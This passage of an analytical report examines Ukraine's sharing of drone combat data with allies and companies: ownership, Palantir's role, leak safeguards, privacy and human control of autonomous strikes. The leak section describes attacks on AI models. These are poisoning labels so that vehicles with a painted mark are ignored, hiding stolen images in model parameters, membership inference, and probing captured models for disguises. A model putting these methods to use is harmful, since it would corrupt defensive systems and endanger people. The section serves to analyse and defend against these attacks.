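How serious the concern is depends largely on where the sensors are placed. An alarm at the fence of a military base would mostly detect people approaching a place they aren't allowed to enter, and vibrations alone can't show whether someone is a protester, a spy or a lost walker. Along a railway or around an airport, the same system could record the movements of many people who are there lawfully. Limiting where the sensors can be used and how long operators keep the recordings would address much of this problem without ending the pilot.

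### What Ukraine can withhold

Because Ukraine keeps the data in place, it can stop a partner from training new models or testing existing ones on new frames, but it cannot easily take back what the partner has already learned. Denmark may use the results of its training in its own defence projects, and a model running on a Danish drone would keep working if Ukraine closed Denmark's account.

Because the data ages, a partner that wants current models has to come back for new frames while the war continues. This helps Ukraine by giving the partner a reason to stay on good terms with Kyiv. But some partners may not need current models. A country preparing for a possible future war may be content with a system that recognises common Russian vehicles, trained once and updated occasionally. A country under attack from Shaheds needs frequent updates, and several countries besides Ukraine are in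 that position. In the week of the March offer, Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern states that had asked for help against Iran's Shaheds.

A ceasefire would weaken Ukraine's bargaining position, because DELTA would presumably supply far fewer new combat images and the existing ones would slowly become outdated. Ukraine therefore has good reason to sign agreements now, while it can still offer new data as well as an archive.

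Partners can also keep some of the value of the labels through the models they train. A developer can run a trained model on footage from another source and use its detections as draft labels for people to correct. This reduces the work of labelling. An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training, took the most time and money. Unless the access agreements forbid it, a partner could use a model from one round of training in Avengers Labs to build up its own dataset.

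What Ukraine receives is harder to measure. British expertise could be very valuable, because data is of little use without a well-defined problem and capable engineers. Brian Streem, chief executive of the drone company Vermeer, told Euromaidan Press that a team of AI engineers given such data would ask what they were supposed to do with it. The declaration sensibly links industry's work to agreed operational problems, but it doesn't specify an amount of research or a delivery date that Ukraine could use to check Britain's contribution. It also doesn't mention a fee, although Lunden suggested that Ukraine might seek revenue from the data.

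The declaration also leaves open who keeps the trained models. Ukraine could ask for a copy of each model before it leaves the platform, which would be easier to enforce than a general promise of cooperation. Companies might refuse, since a model can contain their own valuable work, but they might more readily give Ukraine a narrower right to use the model during the war. Denmark's plan for models that serve both countries' armed forces comes closest to such an arrangement.

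## Ownership, leaks, privacy and human control

### What Palantir gets from Ukraine

Soon after Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in May 2026, the soldier and popular blogger Valerii Markus asked on Facebook what Ukraine was getting for its war data. Dev.ua's *I see a disturbing picture* reports that he called the data Ukraine's "main international capital" and argued that the country could trade it for technology, investment or political guarantees. He gathered from public announcements that Ukraine had given Palantir access in exchange for free software, but said he might be wrong. He asked whether a contract with specific figures existed and who now held the rights. He feared Ukraine was "paying with blood" for data that others would turn into money and influence.

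Ukraine gets useful software from Palantir. Fedorov's list in Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026) includes a system for analysing air attacks, AI for processing intelligence and help with planning strikes deep inside Russia. dev.ua's *PayPal billionaire, secret service money and AI training grounds* describes PRISMA, a system that Palantir helped launch and military intelligence uses to plan long-range drone attacks. It maps where Russian forces shot down earlier drones and suggests routes around those places. The education ministry uses Palantir's tools free of charge under a separate memorandum, so Markus's guess about free software is right for at least one ministry.

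Fedorov, the Defence Ministry and Palantir do not appear to have replied directly to Markus in public. In a later YouTube interview, summarised in dev.ua's *Mikhail Fedorov about Palantir*, Fedorov called the company's software an "IT weapon" that Russia lacks and said Karp was "definitely on the Ukrainian team". This is a fair answer to what Ukraine gains, but not to who holds the rights.

EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* noted in November that the official announcements leave out who owns the datasets, whether Palantir can keep or use them outside the platform, and what either side pays. The same article quotes a 2020 blog post in which Palantir said it does "not and cannot reuse or transfer our clients' data" for its own purposes. This is mildly reassuring, but the post describes a general policy, and a client can agree to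 different terms in a contract.

The Insider's *General AI* (2026) quotes Fedorov as saying, after he met Karp in May, that partners can train their AI models on real data from a modern war. This is weak evidence that Palantir has the right to train its own models on the data, because the ministry had published almost the same words in March, when it opened the data to allied countries and companies in general.

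Palantir can also profit from Ukraine without copying any footage. The Insider describes the country as effectively the company's largest testing ground for military AI. Palantir's engineers learn which functions commanders use and which ones fail in combat, and they can apply those lessons to products for other armies. A contract could forbid the reuse of images, but it could hardly stop engineers from using what they learned. To get a share of that value, Ukraine would have to ask for something else, such as a royalty or a long guarantee of free service. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Palantir built its platforms around speed, flexibility and returns to investors rather than any state's national security, so Ukraine has no reason to expect the company to volunteer such terms.

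The American government might be able to reach the data too. The Swiss army gave up on Palantir's software in December 2025, according to dev.ua, after an internal report concluded that even storing data on servers in Switzerland could not rule out access by American intelligence agencies. The report cited American laws including the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies control, wherever they store it. The risk to Ukraine depends on who runs the Dataroom's servers and who holds the encryption keys, and neither is public. American access is a smaller worry for Ukraine than for neutral Switzerland, because Ukraine depends on American military support.

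Details of Palantir's contracts are often kept secret, but Ukraine's secrecy is unusually complete. In *The Datafication of War*, a briefing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Croft (2025) complains that the company's work for governments is "deliberately opaque", but still reports that Britain's defence ministry paid Palantir's UK subsidiary £190 million over five financial years. No comparable figure is public for the Dataroom. Ukraine could publish the price and the clauses on data rights without revealing anything about the images to Russia.

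The rules for Avengers Labs are much clearer. Besides banning copying, Resolution No. 310 requires each access agreement to state whether the user pays, as Asters explained. The resolution guarantees free use only to Ukrainian firms, so the ministry could charge foreign ones. If the merged platform stops using Palantir's software, the question of rights will matter less for new data but will remain unresolved for everything the Dataroom has processed since January.

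### What the safeguards against leaks cover

Livingstone reported in September that the ministry protects Avengers Labs data by anonymising it, releasing it after a delay and keeping it inside a system from which companies cannot download it.

Anonymising should remove clues to who filmed a scene and where. Drone video often includes the aircraft's coordinates, its height and the time, either on the screen or in the file, and enough of these details would show where a unit flies from. The delay makes any remaining clues less useful. A picture of an occupied trench is much more useful to Russian gunners today than in two months, when the soldiers may have moved. The ban on downloads limits how much an intruder can take, but does little to stop someone photographing a screen.

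The delay also makes the data less valuable to developers, who need recent images. The ministry has not published how long the delay is. It could sensibly vary by subject, because a close-up of a Shahed against the sky usually reveals less about Ukrainian positions than a view of the front line.

None of these measures protects the trained model after it leaves the platform to fly on a drone. The model is too small to contain the whole dataset. If it takes up 20 megabytes and each of the five million frames takes up 100 kilobytes, the model has room for only about four bytes per frame. It may still memorise a few frames, most likely ones that are very unusual or that appear many times. Someone with a copy of the model can also use a technique called membership inference to test whether a particular image was in the training set, since models tend to give higher confidence scores to images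 they trained on. Russia would learn little from this, because it would need to have the image already.

A captured drone is probably a greater danger. If Russian engineers extract a working model from the wreck, they can test it on thousands of pictures of their own vehicles under different nets, cages and paint to find out which disguises prevent detection. They don't need Ukraine's images for this. Encrypting the model on the drone would slow them down, and frequent retraining would make their findings outdated.

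A dishonest developer could smuggle images out inside the model, because companies submit their own training code, which can write images into the model's parameters. If half of a 20-megabyte model held hidden data, it could carry about 100 frames of 100 kilobytes each. Reviewers can make this harder by reading the code and by rounding the parameters before release, which destroys anything hidden in the last digits.

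Vetting companies offers only partial protection, because Russia could still bribe an honest company's employee or steal their password. If each of the Dataroom's 130 companies had five users, the operators would have 650 accounts to watch. They could limit the damage from a compromised account by giving each company data on only the types of target it needs and by logging what every account does.

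Russia could also try to corrupt the data. The simplest way is to put out convincing decoys. If annotators label them as tanks, models learn to waste drones on them. An insider could more subtly label vehicles that carry a certain painted mark as background. Models trained on those frames might then ignore any vehicle with the mark, and ordinary tests would probably miss the problem because few test frames would include the mark. Five thousand such frames would make up only 0.1 per cent of the Avengers Labs dataset.

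The merger makes this risk more serious because a bad batch of labels could affect every company that trains on it. A record of who filmed and labelled each frame would let the ministry trace and remove such a batch. A test set that the regular annotators cannot alter would help detect bad labels.

### People in the footage

Drone video of a war shows soldiers of both armies and can also show prisoners, the dead and civilians. The Dataroom raises few privacy questions because its images show aerial targets, but Avengers Labs raises many more because its dataset includes infantry. Hunder reported in March that foreign companies wanted Ukraine's data partly to teach models to recognise people's behaviour.

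The ministry has not explained what it removes when it anonymises a frame. It says it does this to avoid endangering personnel who are still fighting, which suggests that it removes details of Ukrainian units and positions. That would not protect the privacy of captured Russians or civilians who appear in the footage. According to dev.ua, Palantir supplies the platform for anonymising the Dataroom's data. If so, the original images pass through Palantir's software, although that doesn't mean the company's staff can see them.

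Blurring faces would matter only in frames filmed from close range. A camera with an 80-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, looking straight down from 100 metres, covers a strip of ground about 168 metres wide. Each pixel spans nearly 9 centimetres, so a face is only about two pixels across. From 5 metres, the same face would be more than 30 pixels across, and a relative might well recognise it. Attack drones often film from that close in the last moments of flight. Even with the face blurred, a person can be identifiable from the place, the date and the house in the background. Blurring whole bodies would solve that problem but make the frames useless for training a model to detect infantry.

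Data protection law gives the people in these images limited help. Ukraine's 2010 law on personal data allows other laws to restrict people's rights where national security requires it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to a state's own national security work, but the EU's highest court reads that exclusion narrowly. A private company in Denmark or Germany could not simply assume that having a military customer exempts it. The court has also held that an organisation can share responsibility for personal data it never sees, so a company may have legal duties even if its staff cannot view the images its code processes.

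British law gives companies more leeway. The Data Protection Act 2018 has an exemption for defence purposes that both private firms and public bodies can use. It can lift many duties, including most of those that let people see or erase their data, but only where necessary. The company still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

Neither the EU regulation nor the British act protects the dead. The Third Geneva Convention separately requires states to protect prisoners of war from insults and public curiosity. Showing footage of them in a sales presentation could be public display, but using it to train a model in a closed system is not.

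The ministry could reduce the intrusion while losing little of the data's military value. Developers have no obvious need for close-ups of prisoners or of civilians in their gardens, and annotators, who already examine each frame, could discard them. The ministry can't realistically ask for consent from everyone who appears in footage of tens of thousands of combat flights.

### Who decides to attack

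The ministry's two main uses for models trained on Avengers Labs data give people very different amounts of control. An operator who picks the target for a self-steering drone has seen the object and chosen to attack it, while one who sends a drone to search an area may have chosen only the area and the kinds of target. Interceptors are a separate case because their targets have nobody on board.

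| | Interceptor against a Shahed | Drone steering to a chosen ground target | Drone searching an assigned area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | The operator or the drone | The operator | The drone, unless its mission requires confirmation |
| What a person has seen | Often a radar track or camera image | The target itself | Perhaps only earlier images of the area |
| Serious possible errors | Hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft | Drifting onto another object nearby | Attacking civilians or soldiers who are surrendering |

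The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a human still makes the decision to strike. This is clearly true when an operator picks the target. For a drone searching an area, it depends on what the ministry counts as the decision. The drone might ask its operator for permission before it attacks, or the ministry might count the launch as the decision. The ministry wrote only, in its description of Avengers Labs, that such a system acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which could describe either case.

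The tests in that account mostly assessed steering. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six teams passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

Two hits in three attempts is a fairly low bar, since a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. But if all seven drones had been that inaccurate, the chance of at least six passing would have been only one in 16, so most were probably better. The test is much weaker evidence of whether a drone can choose a lawful target. The ministry did not mention any ambulances, civilian cars or wrecks that the drones had to distinguish from the right vehicle.

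The time between a person's decision and the strike also matters. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds. A civilian could walk into view in that time, but the operator's judgement is at least recent. A drone that searches an area for 20 minutes may find people who were not there when its commander approved the flight.

Critics of autonomous weapons worry most about verification. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Learning to draw a box labelled "infantry" around a human shape does not teach a model to recognise surrender, which may depend on a gesture lasting several seconds. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for strict limits on the rest.

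Accountability is the other main objection. If an operator picks the wrong target, investigators know whose decision to examine, but if a drone picks it, the fault may lie with the commander who chose the area, the company that trained the model or the annotator who mislabelled the frames. Someone also has to set the confidence score at which the drone attacks. If 95 per cent of its choices were correct at that setting, about ten in every 200 attacks would be expected to hit the wrong object, and whoever chose the setting would in effect have accepted that number. Keeping the video, model version and score from each attack would make it much easier to assign responsibility.

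Defenders of autonomy argue first that if every drone had to wait for confirmation, Russia could stop an attack by jamming the radio link. Britain's call for proposals on Avengers Labs reflects the same concern. Ukraine also faces an enemy with more soldiers and equipment, so it gains a lot if one operator can manage several drones. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, Fedorov described greater autonomy as a way to detect targets faster and to "help inform decisions on the battlefield", which still leaves room for a person to decide.

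Jamming is a strong reason to let drones steer themselves once an operator has picked a target, but a weaker reason to let them choose people to attack. Both armies also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. A jammed drone could also return or land instead of attacking. Ukraine would lose some attacks that way, and the main disagreement is over how many it should be willing to lose to avoid killing the wrong people.

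Autonomy is easiest to defend in interception, the Dataroom's original purpose. In a mass attack, a crew that must steer every interceptor by hand may run out of time, and a missed Shahed may kill people on the ground. The objection about targeting people doesn't apply, because the drone has no crew who could surrender. The main dangers are hitting friendly aircraft and dropping debris, which operators can reduce by keeping interceptors to airspace closed to other traffic.

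The merged platform could support all three uses, and the ministry could set different rules for each. The ministry might let interceptors choose their own targets, allow area searches only for military vehicles in places that civilians have left, and require an operator's confirmation before any attack on a person. Attacks on vehicles would still need care, since people ride in them and some vehicles carry the wounded. In its account of the drone tests, the ministry said that it and Brave1 follow ethical principles for using AI in defence, but it didn't list them.
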